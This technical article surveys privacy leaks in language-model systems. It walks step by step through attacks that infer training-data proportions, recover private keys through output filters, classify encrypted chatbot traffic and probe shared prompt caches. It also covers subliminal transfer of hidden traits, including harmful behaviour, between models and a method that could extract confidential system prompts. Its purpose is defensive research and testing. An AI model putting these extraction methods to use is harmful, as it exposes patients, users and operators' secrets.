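The generation-based attack needs only ordinary access to the model. The attacker has the model continue an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" thousands of times. Another model labels each result, for example by whether the patient is a woman, and the attacker discards unclear cases. The attacker then uses the share of women in the remaining texts as an estimate of their share in the training data. In these tests, the attacker generated 2,000 texts from each of three openings, though in one experiment 500 were enough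 to bring the average error below two percentage points.

The word-frequency attack needs much more preparation. The attacker must have similar data and must know how the operator trained the model and on how many records. It works as follows:

1. Make datasets with different shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and train five or six shadow models for each share.
2. Generate texts from every shadow model, and measure how often each word appears.
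3. Choose the words that best predict the share of women. For one model, these included "his", "her" and "female".
4. Train a statistical model to estimate the share from the frequencies of those words.
5. Measure the same frequencies in the target model's texts, and read off the estimate.

How well the attacks work depends on what the target model learned to write. In "chat-completion" training, it learns to produce the whole conversation, including the patient's part. In "question-answering" training, it learns to produce only the doctor's answers, which mention the patient's gender less often. The researchers trained models on datasets in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. The table shows the errors in percentage points, averaged over these three shares.

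| Model | Generation, whole conversation | Word frequency, whole conversation | Generation, answers only | Word frequency, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Always answering "50%" would give an average error of 13.3 points. When the models had learned only the answers, the generation-based attack did worse than this, and the word-frequency attack on Pythia did barely better. Both attacks were accurate on models trained on whole conversations. The word-frequency attack also depended on knowing which base model the operator had fine-tuned. For a model that had learned only the answers, building the shadow models on the wrong base increased the error from about 7 to 20 points.

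Diagnoses appear in both halves of a conversation, so they leaked under both kinds of training. For Llama-3 trained on whole conversations, the generation-based estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (true share 5.1%) and 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%). The error was much larger for childbirth, at 4.6 points (10.6%). The original Llama-3 seldom wrote about childbirth, and fine-tuning may have only partly overcome this.

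### A worked estimate

Suppose an outsider has a hospital's model write 1,000 patient notes, and 640 of them describe women. The estimated share of women in the training data is 64%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000), or about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 67%.

The information is only in the proportion of notes with a given characteristic, so none of the 1,000 notes has to describe a real patient. A pattern detector might find no identifiers, and a linguistic judge would be right to pass every note, since a note about an invented woman with a sore knee reveals nothing private about anyone.

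The margin of 3 points covers only random variation in the notes the model wrote. The estimate also assumes that the model reproduces the mix of patients in its training data, and this assumption can be badly wrong. Before fine-tuning, the three models in the table above wrote about women 63% to 68% of the time. An estimate of 64% could therefore come entirely from the base model, even if only 30% of the hospital's patients were women.

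The outsider should run the same prompts on the base model. If it also writes about women 64% of the time, the outsider learns little from the result. If it does so 40% of the time, the hospital's data probably raised the figure, though not necessarily all the way to the true share. The operator knows the true share, so it can use the same comparison to check how far fine-tuning moved the model towards it.

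### Training the model to hide the share

If a model's outputs reveal a proportion in its training data, an operator can train the model to produce a different proportion. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, did this with two standard methods for shaping a model's behaviour after its main training. GRPO has the model write a batch of texts and rewards those that bring the batch closer to a target. If the target is 50% women, it rewards texts about women when the batch has too few and texts about men when it has too many. DPO trains the model on pairs of texts in which the preferred one moves the share towards the target.

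Both methods made the attacks less accurate while keeping the models almost as useful. The researchers tested the defences against four openings not used in training, such as an instruction to imagine a consultation. On models trained on whole conversations, the average error of the generation-based attack rose from 4.2 points to 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. A model that always wrote about women exactly half the time would have produced an error of 13.3 points, so the texts still contained some information about the training data, especially with GRPO.

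Outputs can also reveal something about the true share when a model misses its target. In another test, digestive disorders made up 12.7% of the training data and the target was 5%. After GRPO, they made up about 7.8% of the model's texts. An attacker who knew the target could infer that the true share was probably higher.

The word-frequency attack also became less accurate, but it still did better than a constant guess for models trained on whole conversations. Under the new openings, the frequency of "her" still had a correlation above 0.9 with the true share of women for both methods. An operator would also have to choose in advance each property it wants to hide, because training towards a balanced share of women isn't designed to hide the share of patients with HIV. The researchers tested only the two known attacks and acknowledge that a company could use the same training to hide biases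 in its data that ought to be public.

### How a trait passes through number sequences

Companies often use one model's outputs to train another, so the "reader" of an output can be a model. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can pick up a preference from a teacher model through text that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The usual experiment, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe it, goes like this:

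1. Tell a model that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, and collect thousands of replies.
3. Discard every reply that isn't a plain list of numbers in the requested format, so that no explicit reference to owls remains.
4. Train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists that are left.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

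The student names owls more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful behaviour, and used computer code and mathematical reasoning as well as numbers. In a later study, researchers transmitted attitudes towards political figures.

The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, so its outputs violate non-interference even though no list mentions owls. The student learns to imitate the changed numbers. Because it started with the same weights as the teacher, the easiest way to imitate them also makes it more likely to favor owls.

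This explains why the effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. A different model wouldn't have the same accidental connections between owls and particular numbers. Hadley and Gultepe tested the explanation by adding random noise to a model's weights, then using the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one small model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that much of it depends on meaningless connections. They caution that this doesn't prove noise is the cause in unmodified models.

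However, traits have also passed between models that don't share a base model when the teacher's outputs covered a broad range of subjects, according to recent work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). So a company can't assume that outputs from an unrelated model are safe to train on.

### Attempts to detect the trait

Cloud and colleagues asked language models to judge the data, and also put many examples in a model's context to see whether it could name the trait. Neither method worked. Since then, researchers have used the model's weights to look for the trait, and their methods differ greatly in what the auditor has to know beforehand.

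Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. It uses gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model's weights. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of the method on three models, with three animal preferences for each model. The auditor must already suspect a trait, because the method needs examples of the behaviour, such as replies that name dogs. The tests also used the weights of a model that already had the preference.

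The best version, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. When a Qwen model had learned to prefer dogs, the 10% of number tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to produce the full effect. It was less successful for elephants in the same model. When it ranked whole replies instead of tokens, it found almost nothing in the OLMo model for any animal except dogs. The researchers couldn't explain these differences. A method based on "divergence tokens" was better in most cases. It marks the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers, so the auditor needs access to several such teachers.

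An auditor could also inspect the original model's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads the data. Hadley and Gultepe compared activations on 512 of the teacher's replies with those on 512 replies from a model without the preference, and found no sign of the animal. When they had given the teacher its preference with a steering vector, a set of values added to its activations, gradients pointed towards the right animal in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. Gradients were not useful when the preference came from a system prompt. The auditor also needs a steering vector for each animal to compare with the gradients, so the check can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to find an unexpected trait.

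In unsupervised discovery, an auditor looks for a trait without a list of candidates. One way is to compare the student's activations before and after training and check which words the change makes more likely. These were words such as "Cats" and "Dog" for students of steered teachers, but were mostly unrelated to the animal for students of prompted teachers. The auditor can do this only after the student has learned the trait.

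Hu and colleagues had more success with text optimisation. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that makes the teacher's replies most probable, because that should be the prompt the teacher actually had. It first finds a set of numerical values that works in place of a written prompt. It then asks the model to put these values into words and builds a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that make the replies most probable. In one run on data from a cat-loving teacher, the resulting prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

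SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on a Qwen model, using 10,000 replies per dataset. The best earlier method did so in seven runs, and the others in none. SALVE's prompts improved predictions of the data about three quarters as much as the teacher's real prompt would have.

| Method | What the auditor needs beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading the data | The data | Found nothing |
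| Data attribution | A suspected trait and a model that has it | Worked for some models and animals |
| Divergence tokens | Teachers with other traits | Usually the best way to find the responsible tokens |
| Activations on the data | The original model and comparison data | Found nothing |
| Gradients on the data | The original model and a vector for each suspected trait | Worked only for steered teachers, and better in Gemma |
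| Activations before and after training | The original model and the trained student | Clear for steered teachers, but mostly unhelpful for prompted ones |
| SALVE | The original model's weights | Named the trait in 18 of 20 runs |

SALVE is the only method in the table that reliably identified a prompted teacher's trait without being given a candidate trait and before anyone had trained a student. It also recovered the trait from some datasets that had failed to change the student. Small changes to the training could make the trait transfer from those datasets, so a student that seems unaffected doesn't prove that its data is free of the trait. SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. An auditor should also run it on data from a model with no special instructions, to measure how often it identifies a trait that isn't there.

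The reasoning behind SALVE applies to other system prompts too. If an operator uses a model whose weights are public, a competitor could in principle collect enough harmless replies and search for the confidential prompt that best explains them. The main tests recovered a simple preference that dominated the prompt, and a long prompt with many unrelated rules would probably be harder to recover. An operator can run the same search on its own model's replies before release.

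## Checking what blocks, edits and timing reveal

A reader can learn something from a missing reply, a gap where a filter removed a sentence, or the time a reply took. None of these signals are in the text the filter checks, and the filter causes some of them.

### A refusal that reveals a salary

Suppose a company's chatbot may give the highest salary in a group but must not reveal what any individual earns. A user asks for the highest of three salaries, and the chatbot answers 50,000. The user then asks for the highest of the first two. If that is also 50,000, the chatbot can answer safely, because the third salary could be anything up to 50,000. If it is lower, the answer would show that the third person earns 50,000, so the chatbot refuses. But because it refuses only in this case, the refusal also reveals that the third person earns 50,000.

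Computer scientists call this kind of check query auditing, and they call the program that does it an auditor. In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) pointed out that a method for checking a finished list of answers can fail when the system has to decide whether to answer each question in turn, because refusals also reveal information.

A later answer can also make an earlier refusal revealing. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example in which every value lies between 0 and 100 and nobody may learn any value to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two values, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second value therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. The auditor approved the second question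 because it didn't take its earlier refusal into account.

### Deciding without the protected data

As a remedy, Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed deciding whether to refuse without looking at the protected data. A simulatable auditor uses only the questions and the answers it has already given. The reader has these too and could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the salary example, the auditor considers every set of three salaries with a maximum of 5. For some of these sets, answering the next question would expose the third salary, so the auditor refuses whatever the real salaries are.

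The drawback is more needless refusals. If each of the three people is equally likely to be the top earner, the answer would have been harmless two-thirds of the time.

The earlier test for averages, which treats each answer as an equation, already meets this condition if salaries can take any value. Whether the equations determine Ann's salary then depends on who is in each group, not on what they earn. But the test can fail for yes-or-no facts. In another of Shmatikov's examples, adapted here to a disease, exactly one person has the disease in each of three groups: A, B and C; B and D; and A and D. These equations have many solutions if the values can be any numbers, but if each value must be 0 or 1, the only solution is that C and D have the disease.

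A count can also show that everyone in a group has the disease, or that nobody does. Any count might do this, so an auditor that had to rule it out without looking at the data would refuse every count. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a later method for sums, maxima, minima and other statistics that also aims to prevent leaks through refusals.

### Using a filter to confirm a guess

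An output filter with a list of secrets can leak them in the same way. Suppose it blocks any reply that contains the code 37, and a user asks the chatbot to repeat each number from 00 to 99 in a separate message. The only number that doesn't arrive is the code. This works even if the model has never had access to the code, because the filter checks each reply against it.

Edits can be just as revealing. Suppose a user asks the clinic's chatbot to write a sentence about each staff member, saying that they are having dialysis, and the filter deletes only the sentence about Dana Reid. The deletion suggests that her sentence was true. If the filter had deleted every sentence about an employee's health, it would not have singled her out. Replacing a name with one asterisk per character also reveals the name's length, so all placeholders should be the same length.

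An ordinary output filter can't fully meet the standard of simulatable auditing, because the reply it checks may depend on the secret. An operator can get closer by writing rules about types of information instead of particular secrets. For example, the filter could block every string in the format of an access key, whether or not the key is real. A block would then reveal nothing about the operator's list, but the filter would also remove the sample keys that programmers need in documentation. For short codes, refusing all requests to repeat or test a guess is safer.

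### Filters that reveal training data

A filter against memorised text has to check outputs against the training data, so its decisions can reveal what that data contains. If it blocks every sequence from the training data, any sequence that gets through can't have been there. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes a membership test based on this for filters such as MemFree.

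A missing sequence is harder to interpret, because the model might not have written it even without a filter. The researchers therefore repeated the passage several times in the prompt, which makes a capable model very likely to continue it. If the passage was still missing from the output, the filter had probably blocked it.

Researchers tested for this weakness in a real product, GitHub's Copilot. They took changes made to a public software library on different dates and checked which ones Copilot could write with its filter on. It could write all the changes made after October 2021, so GitHub had probably last collected training data around then. Some older changes also got through, so the test was more reliable for estimating that date than for telling whether any single passage was in the training data.

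In a second test, Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, an open model, a filter that blocked sequences of 20 tokens. They added 1,000 private keys to the filter but did not train the model on them, so any information about the keys had to come from the filter. Starting from the standard first line of a key file, they recovered about 90% of the keys.

A private key is far too long to guess in one attempt, but the filter blocked partial matches, so the researchers could confirm the key one token at a time. Blocking partial disclosures makes a filter easier to exploit. For example, a reader may need 10,000 guesses to find a four-digit code if the filter blocks only the complete code, but 40 are enough, ten for each digit, if it also blocks any correct beginning.

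The attack took an average of about 340,000 requests, or nearly four days at one per second. Limiting requests would slow it down, and monitoring should detect so many near-identical requests. Shorter secrets would take far fewer requests.

Training the model with differential privacy doesn't prevent this leak, because the filter still consults the original text. Removing near-duplicates before training can cause a related leak. If an attacker plants near-copies of a record, whether those copies survive may reveal whether the record was in the data. In one test with images, the real privacy loss was at least seven times the calculated limit. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models memorise repeated data much more.

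They also tested a filter that rejects an image if it resembles one that any user has already sent. By submitting images themselves, they correctly identified all 1,000 that other users had sent, with no false positives among 1,000 that had not been sent. A monitor that combines evidence from several accounts could leak information similarly if one user's request can cause another user's request to be refused. Judging each account separately would prevent this, but attackers could then split their requests among accounts.

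Copilot's filter was the only widely used one Debenedetti and colleagues knew of that compared outputs with the whole training set. Their Copilot result is from 2023 and may not hold for the current product, but the reasoning applies to any filter whose decisions depend on private data.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

The next kind of reader is an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. Encryption hides the words of a reply, but not how much data the chatbot sends or when. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) explains that the usual protocols scramble the content but change its length and timing only slightly.

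Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it. If encryption and formatting add 100 bytes to every packet, and " asthma" and " diabetes" are each a single token including the leading space, their packets will be 107 and 109 bytes long. One packet reveals little, since many words have the same length, but a reply may contain hundreds of packets. According to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that the sequence of token lengths could be enough to reconstruct plausible sentences.

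Timing can also reveal information when a model uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text then tends to arrive faster and in larger groups. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that packet size and timing therefore depend on the input, and that an eavesdropper can use them to learn sensitive information from encrypted conversations.

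### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify the subject of a conversation without reconstructing its words. Their test worked as follows:

1. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models.
2. They also sent each model 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They added random spaces to all the questions so that stored copies of earlier prompts wouldn't affect the timing.
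3. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted packets and the gaps between them.
4. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that they had kept out of training.

Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% because nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models and 71% for the most resistant one. For many models, classifiers did far better with packet sizes than with timing. One type of classifier scored 100% on Mistral Large from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone.

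Real eavesdroppers would have to find much rarer conversations. McDonald and Bar Or projected how well a classifier would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that it could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That estimate is less certain than it sounds. The published precision figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,300 conversations could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.13%, or 13 false alarms in 10,000 conversations. It would catch the one relevant conversation only a fifth of the time, so more than 98% of its alarms could be false. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, also warns that the amount and variety of the data limit these projections.

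The unrelated questions also made the task easier, since few would have had answers like those about money laundering. A question about tax evasion might be harder to tell apart from one about money laundering. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper could combine several conversations from the same person.

### Padding, batching and extra packets

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their main results before the fixes. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each streamed message, in a field called "obfuscation". Microsoft's Azure service adopted the same method, and Mistral added a similar field called "p".

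The table shows how three defences affect the classifiers' scores for GPT-4o mini. The padding result comes from real Azure traffic, and the other two come from simulated changes to recorded OpenAI traffic.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears later and in larger pieces |
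| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

GPT-4o mini was unusually difficult to protect. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models in the batching test. But batching isn't always enough, since Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time and still had a score of 91%.

Random padding hides individual token lengths better than it hides the length of the whole reply. If each of 400 tokens receives between 0 and 15 extra characters, the padding adds 3,000 characters on average, with a standard deviation of only about 92. An eavesdropper can subtract 3,000 and estimate the length of a 1,800-character reply to within about 5%.

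Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to matter in practice. The projections partly support this view. Before the fix, GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% in the main test, about the same as the padded version in the table. At that score, a classifier that caught a tenth of the target conversations would have a projected precision of only 2.3%, though a better classifier could raise that figure.

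Padding every packet to the same size hides token lengths completely, and sending packets at fixed intervals hides the timing gaps between them. Doing both uses more bandwidth and slows the reply. The operator also has to pad the number of packets, or the reply's total length will still show.

A simpler option is to send the complete reply at once, padded to one of a few standard sizes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would keep the user waiting eight seconds for a 400-token reply. For highly sensitive secrets, the filter may already need to check the complete reply before showing any of it, in which case waiting for the full reply adds little delay.

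*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends this research to identifying the model behind encrypted traffic. Rewording the prompts reduced the attack's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, also reduced accuracy, but not consistently. The attack combines packet sizes, timing, bursts and rates, so according to the study, a defence has to disguise all of them together.

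### Delays that reveal a cached prompt

A reader can learn from timing without intercepting anyone's traffic. A model has to process a prompt before it can answer, and many providers cache the results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that the time before the first token can therefore show whether the start of a prompt is in the cache.

Suppose a long document takes one second to process, or 0.2 seconds if it is cached. Another customer who sends the same opening and gets a reply in 0.2 seconds can infer that someone has used it recently. By trying different openings, an attacker may be able to reconstruct a prompt piece by piece. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

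The most direct remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. This takes more computing, because the system can no longer reuse one customer's work for another. If 1,000 customers send the same 5,000-token public document, the provider has to process five million tokens instead of 5,000. Providers can reduce the extra computing by keeping a shared cache for text they know is public.

Giving each customer a separate cache isn't enough if one customer serves many people. A clinic may have a single account with the model's provider, so two of its patients could still share a cache. The clinic would need a separate cache for each patient's data, and could share only the standard instructions across patients.

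Another remedy is to delay cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones. Delaying only the first token doesn't work when replies are streamed, as *Mirage* (2026) explains. If a model writes 20 tokens a second and the system holds the first for 0.8 seconds, about 16 more will be ready when the first is released. They will then appear in a burst that reveals the delay.

*Mirage* therefore controls the timing of the later tokens as well. It delays replies to the 97th percentile of the time for uncached prompts. This is slower than delaying them to the average, but faster methods that imitate the spread of uncached times left detectable differences among the slowest replies. It applies these delays only to traffic that looks like an attack, so ordinary users don't have to wait, but the protection depends on recognising the attacker.

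A filter can itself create timing differences. As described earlier, running a linguistic judge only on replies written with a protected record in the context takes the least compute. But if the judge takes three seconds, the reader can infer from the delay that such a record was there. A filter that sends only suspicious replies to a slower check has the same problem, as does one that redraws each 37, since redrawing takes time. The operator can avoid this by choosing checks based only on the user's request and releasing all replies to that type of request after the same interval. The interval has to be long enough for the slowest check, so most users will wait longer than necessary.

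### A test procedure

An operator can test for these leaks by comparing runs that differ only in the secret:

1. Set up two copies of the whole system, including the filter. Give them different secrets, such as calendar entries for dialysis and jury service, and change the filter's list to match.
2. Send the same requests to both copies in random order, from outside the company's network. Include ordinary requests and some that ask the model to repeat a guess.
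3. Record every block and edit, the length of each reply, the size of each packet, the time to the first packet and the gaps between packets.
4. Compare the results. Then train a classifier to identify the secret from these measurements without the text, and score it on runs that it didn't see in training.
5. Repeat the test with the same secret in both copies, as a control.
6. Test the cache separately. Send a long prompt from one account, then send that prompt and a new one of the same length from a second account. Repeat this with many prompts and compare the times to the first packet.

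Even a small difference in how often the filter blocks replies can help a reader infer a secret. Suppose the filter blocks 50 of 1,000 replies with one secret and 20 of 1,000 with the other. The difference is 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 4.6), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A single reply reveals little, but a reader could send 100 requests and guess the first secret if the filter blocks four or more replies. That guess would have a true positive rate of about 74% and a false positive rate of about 14%, for an advantage of 0.60.

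To check timing, the operator should compare the slowest replies as well as the averages. If a judge adds three seconds to one reply in a hundred, the reader who gets that reply will have no trouble noticing the delay, but the average rises by only 0.03 seconds, which normal variation in network speed could easily hide.

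## Limiting inference that cannot be detected

Tests can miss leaks that a more patient or better-informed reader would find, but some measures limit what a reader can learn even if no one can detect the leak. The simplest is to withhold the secret from the model. The operator needs the others only for tasks that the model cannot do without the secret.

### Keep the secret away from the model

The clinic's chatbot needs the hours when the physiotherapist is away, but not her diagnosis. A small program can read the calendar and pass on only those hours. The chatbot then can't reveal more about her health than the hours do, however patients word their questions. Fairoze and colleagues argue that the problem is architectural, because outputs will carry information about a secret as long as it shares the context window with the text the model is writing.

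Some tasks need the secret only in the finished text. The model can write PATIENT-NAME where a name belongs in a letter, and ordinary software can fill in the real name afterwards. That software has to check that the recipient is entitled to the name, or anyone could ask for a sentence containing PATIENT-NAME and read the name in the result. The surrounding text can also give clues about the patient, such as a pronoun that may reveal their gender.

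Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, measured how much it helps to remove personal details from a model's input. They had a model paraphrase court cases in which people had labelled the personal details. An attacker who had the model's weights and the rest of the document then tried to pick the real details from five candidates. When the model had the full document and an instruction to protect privacy, the best attack was right 63% of the time. When the labelled details were removed from the model's copy, the best attack was right 29% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The paraphrase can't have revealed details that the model never received, so the nine points above guessing must come from clues in the rest of the document or from wrong candidates that were easy to rule out.

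An assistant that searches a collection of documents should use the reader's permissions, so that documents the reader can't open never enter the context. If they did enter, telling the model to ignore them wouldn't remove them. The assistant should also give the same reply for a forbidden document as for a missing one, because "You don't have access to *Redundancies, June*" reveals that the document exists.

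An assistant that books a hospital appointment and then emails the user's manager should do these jobs in separate contexts. If the email depends on the appointment, software can pass the second context a fixed phrase such as "busy on Tuesday from 2 to 5". A free-text summary or a shared memory file could carry traces of everything else in the first context.

This protection is complete for whatever the operator removes, but not for clues that remain, such as the physiotherapist's hours. The operator also has to keep permissions up to date and pay for extra model calls, and users get worse help when the missing detail matters. For example, an assistant that doesn't know a user has diabetes can't consider that when choosing a restaurant.

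### Restrict the replies to a fixed set

If the model needs the secret, the operator can limit how many different replies it can give. One of N possible replies carries at most log₂ N bits, and k replies carry at most k × log₂ N. With twenty approved replies, each reply carries at most 4.32 bits. A free-text reply of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 can carry up to about 1,560 bits. Ordinary replies reveal far less about a secret, but the size of the vocabulary doesn't guarantee this.

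If each reply comes from a set of N possible replies, it can multiply a reader's best chance of guessing the secret by at most N. With four possible replies, a 1% chance of guessing a two-digit code can rise to at most 4% after one reply and 16% after two.

The count of possible outputs must include every difference that the reader can observe. If the chatbot can send each of four replies either immediately or after a delay, it has eight possible outputs. Blocking a reply counts as another output, and a reply with a blank that can hold any of 16 appointment times counts as 16 outputs.

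Restricting a model to a small set of replies works best for protecting long secrets. A random password of 20 characters from a set of 94 contains about 131 bits, so a reader would need at least 132 yes-or-no answers to be sure of learning all of it, and the operator can cut the reader off long before then. But a single yes or no can disclose whether someone has a disease. For such a short secret, restricting the replies gives no protection unless the choice between them depends only on the question or includes some noise.

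The main drawback is that a chatbot with only twenty possible replies is little more than a menu. That may be acceptable for confirming bookings, and the operator can still use a language model to work out which booking the user means.

### Train the model so its outputs don't vary with the secret

For free-form replies, an operator could try to train the model towards non-interference, as Fairoze and colleagues suggest for secrets with a small, known set of values. For a two-digit code, the model would learn to write each of the 100 values equally often in a list of random numbers, whichever value it is protecting. This would remove the evidence left by suppression, the model's habit of avoiding the protected value.

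The training would have to cover whole replies, not just random numbers, because the length of a reply can also help to reveal the code. For example, the operator could give the model pairs of contexts that differ only in the code and penalise it when the same reply is more likely in one than in the other. With 100 codes, the operator can include all of them.

The model would also have to refuse to answer "What is the code?" while still writing 37 at the normal rate in random lists. An exact-match filter that removed 37 from the lists would cancel the effect of this training, because 37 would then appear less often than normal.

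Free-text secrets are harder to protect, because nobody can list the alternatives. Fairoze and colleagues say that training on enough different secrets might generalise to new ones, but leave this open. They also haven't tested simpler changes at deployment, such as altering replies at random or making them all the same length.

Training of this kind gives no guarantee, even for short codes. It can reduce leakage on prompts like those used in training, but the operator would have to check every new version with a trained decoder. A company that only rents access to the model may also be unable to train it.

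### Add noise to the answers

Differential privacy does give a guarantee, because the operator chooses the amount of noise and can calculate its effect. Let M be a procedure that produces outputs partly at random. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

When δ is zero, no output can multiply a reader's odds between the two datasets by more than e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the reader already knows, so the operator doesn't have to predict who will read the output.

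Randomised response is a simple example from surveys on sensitive subjects. To answer "Does this patient have the disease?", the system tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the system gives the true answer. If it lands tails, the system tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. The answer is true three times in four.

A "yes" has a probability of 3/4 if the patient has the disease and 1/4 if not, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 3, and a "no" divides them by 3. This gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.10, with δ = 0.

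If the system tosses new coins for each answer, a reader can learn more by asking again. The factors multiply, so the values of ε add up, which is called composition. The table shows the most a reader can learn, which happens when every answer is "yes".

| Independent answers | Total ε | Odds multiplied by | Belief, starting at 50% | Belief, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
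| 2 | 2.20 | 9 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 3.30 | 27 | 96.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 4.39 | 81 | 98.8% | 45% |

Four answers can therefore move even odds to 81 to 1. If the system stores its first noisy answer and returns it each time, repeating the same question reveals nothing more. The system still has to count different questions that reveal the same fact, such as "Does she need dialysis?" and "Have her kidneys failed?" Once the reader has used up the total ε that the operator allows, the system has to stop answering.

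An operator who holds all the data can add noise to a total instead of to each person's answer, which gives much more accurate results for large groups. Suppose the salary chatbot treats every salary as between 0 and 100,000. Changing one salary can then move the average of ten people by up to 10,000. For ε = ln 3, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 10,000 / 1.10, or about 9,100. With 1,000 people, the average size falls to about 91.

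This noise also protects against differencing. If the chatbot adds it to the average salaries in sales with and without Ann, the manager who converts those averages to totals and subtracts one from the other will get an estimate of her salary that is typically off by more than 100,000. But an average salary that is off by 9,100 isn't much use to an honest manager, so differential privacy suits large groups far better than small teams.

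### Private text generation

Adding noise to a number is simple, but a sentence with random words in it soon becomes nonsense. Methods for text therefore apply the noise or limit while the model chooses each token. Some use private prediction, which protects the model's outputs but not its weights, so the weights must stay secret. Every token generated this way uses up part of the privacy budget, whereas private training uses it only during training, after which the model can answer any number of questions.

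DP-Fusion, a method by Thareja and colleagues, protects labelled words in a document. It runs the model once without those words and once with each group of them, such as names or dates. It then mixes the next-word probabilities, giving the runs with private words only as much weight as a preset limit allows. Suppose "Monday" has a 1% probability of being the next word without the private date and 61% with it. If the limit allows a 5% weight for the run with the date, the final probability is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 61%, or 4%, so the date still has some influence on the output, but much less.

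Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, generate new documents that resemble a private collection. For each token, their method runs the model once for each document in a small batch and once with none. It limits how far any document can change the scores that the model gives to possible tokens, averages the changes and then picks a token at random. The privacy loss, in a measure that converts to ε, is

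TC² / (2B²τ²),

where T is the maximum number of tokens, C the limit on each document's influence, B the number of documents in the batch and τ the temperature. Doubling the length of the text doubles the loss, and doubling the batch cuts it to a quarter if the other settings stay the same.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, protect the records used to fine-tune a model. Their method works as follows:

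1. Make 128 overlapping subsets of the private data, with each record in exactly 64 of them. Train a small add-on to a public model for each subset, and secretly choose one subset as the real one.
2. For each token, have the public model propose 200 candidates. Each of the 128 private models then votes for one.
3. If all the models agree, output that token. If they disagree, add noise to the vote of the real subset's model and output the token with the highest noisy score.

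When the models agree on a token, that token can't help anyone work out which subset is real, so it needs no noise. In tests with GPT-2 Small and 2,048 Wikipedia articles, all 128 models agreed on about 83% of tokens.

The three methods protect different things, so the figures in the table can't be used to rank them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, with 1 as the best possible score. Similarity measures how closely a collection of generated hospital notes matches a collection of real ones.

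| Method | What it protects | Privacy limit | Quality | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
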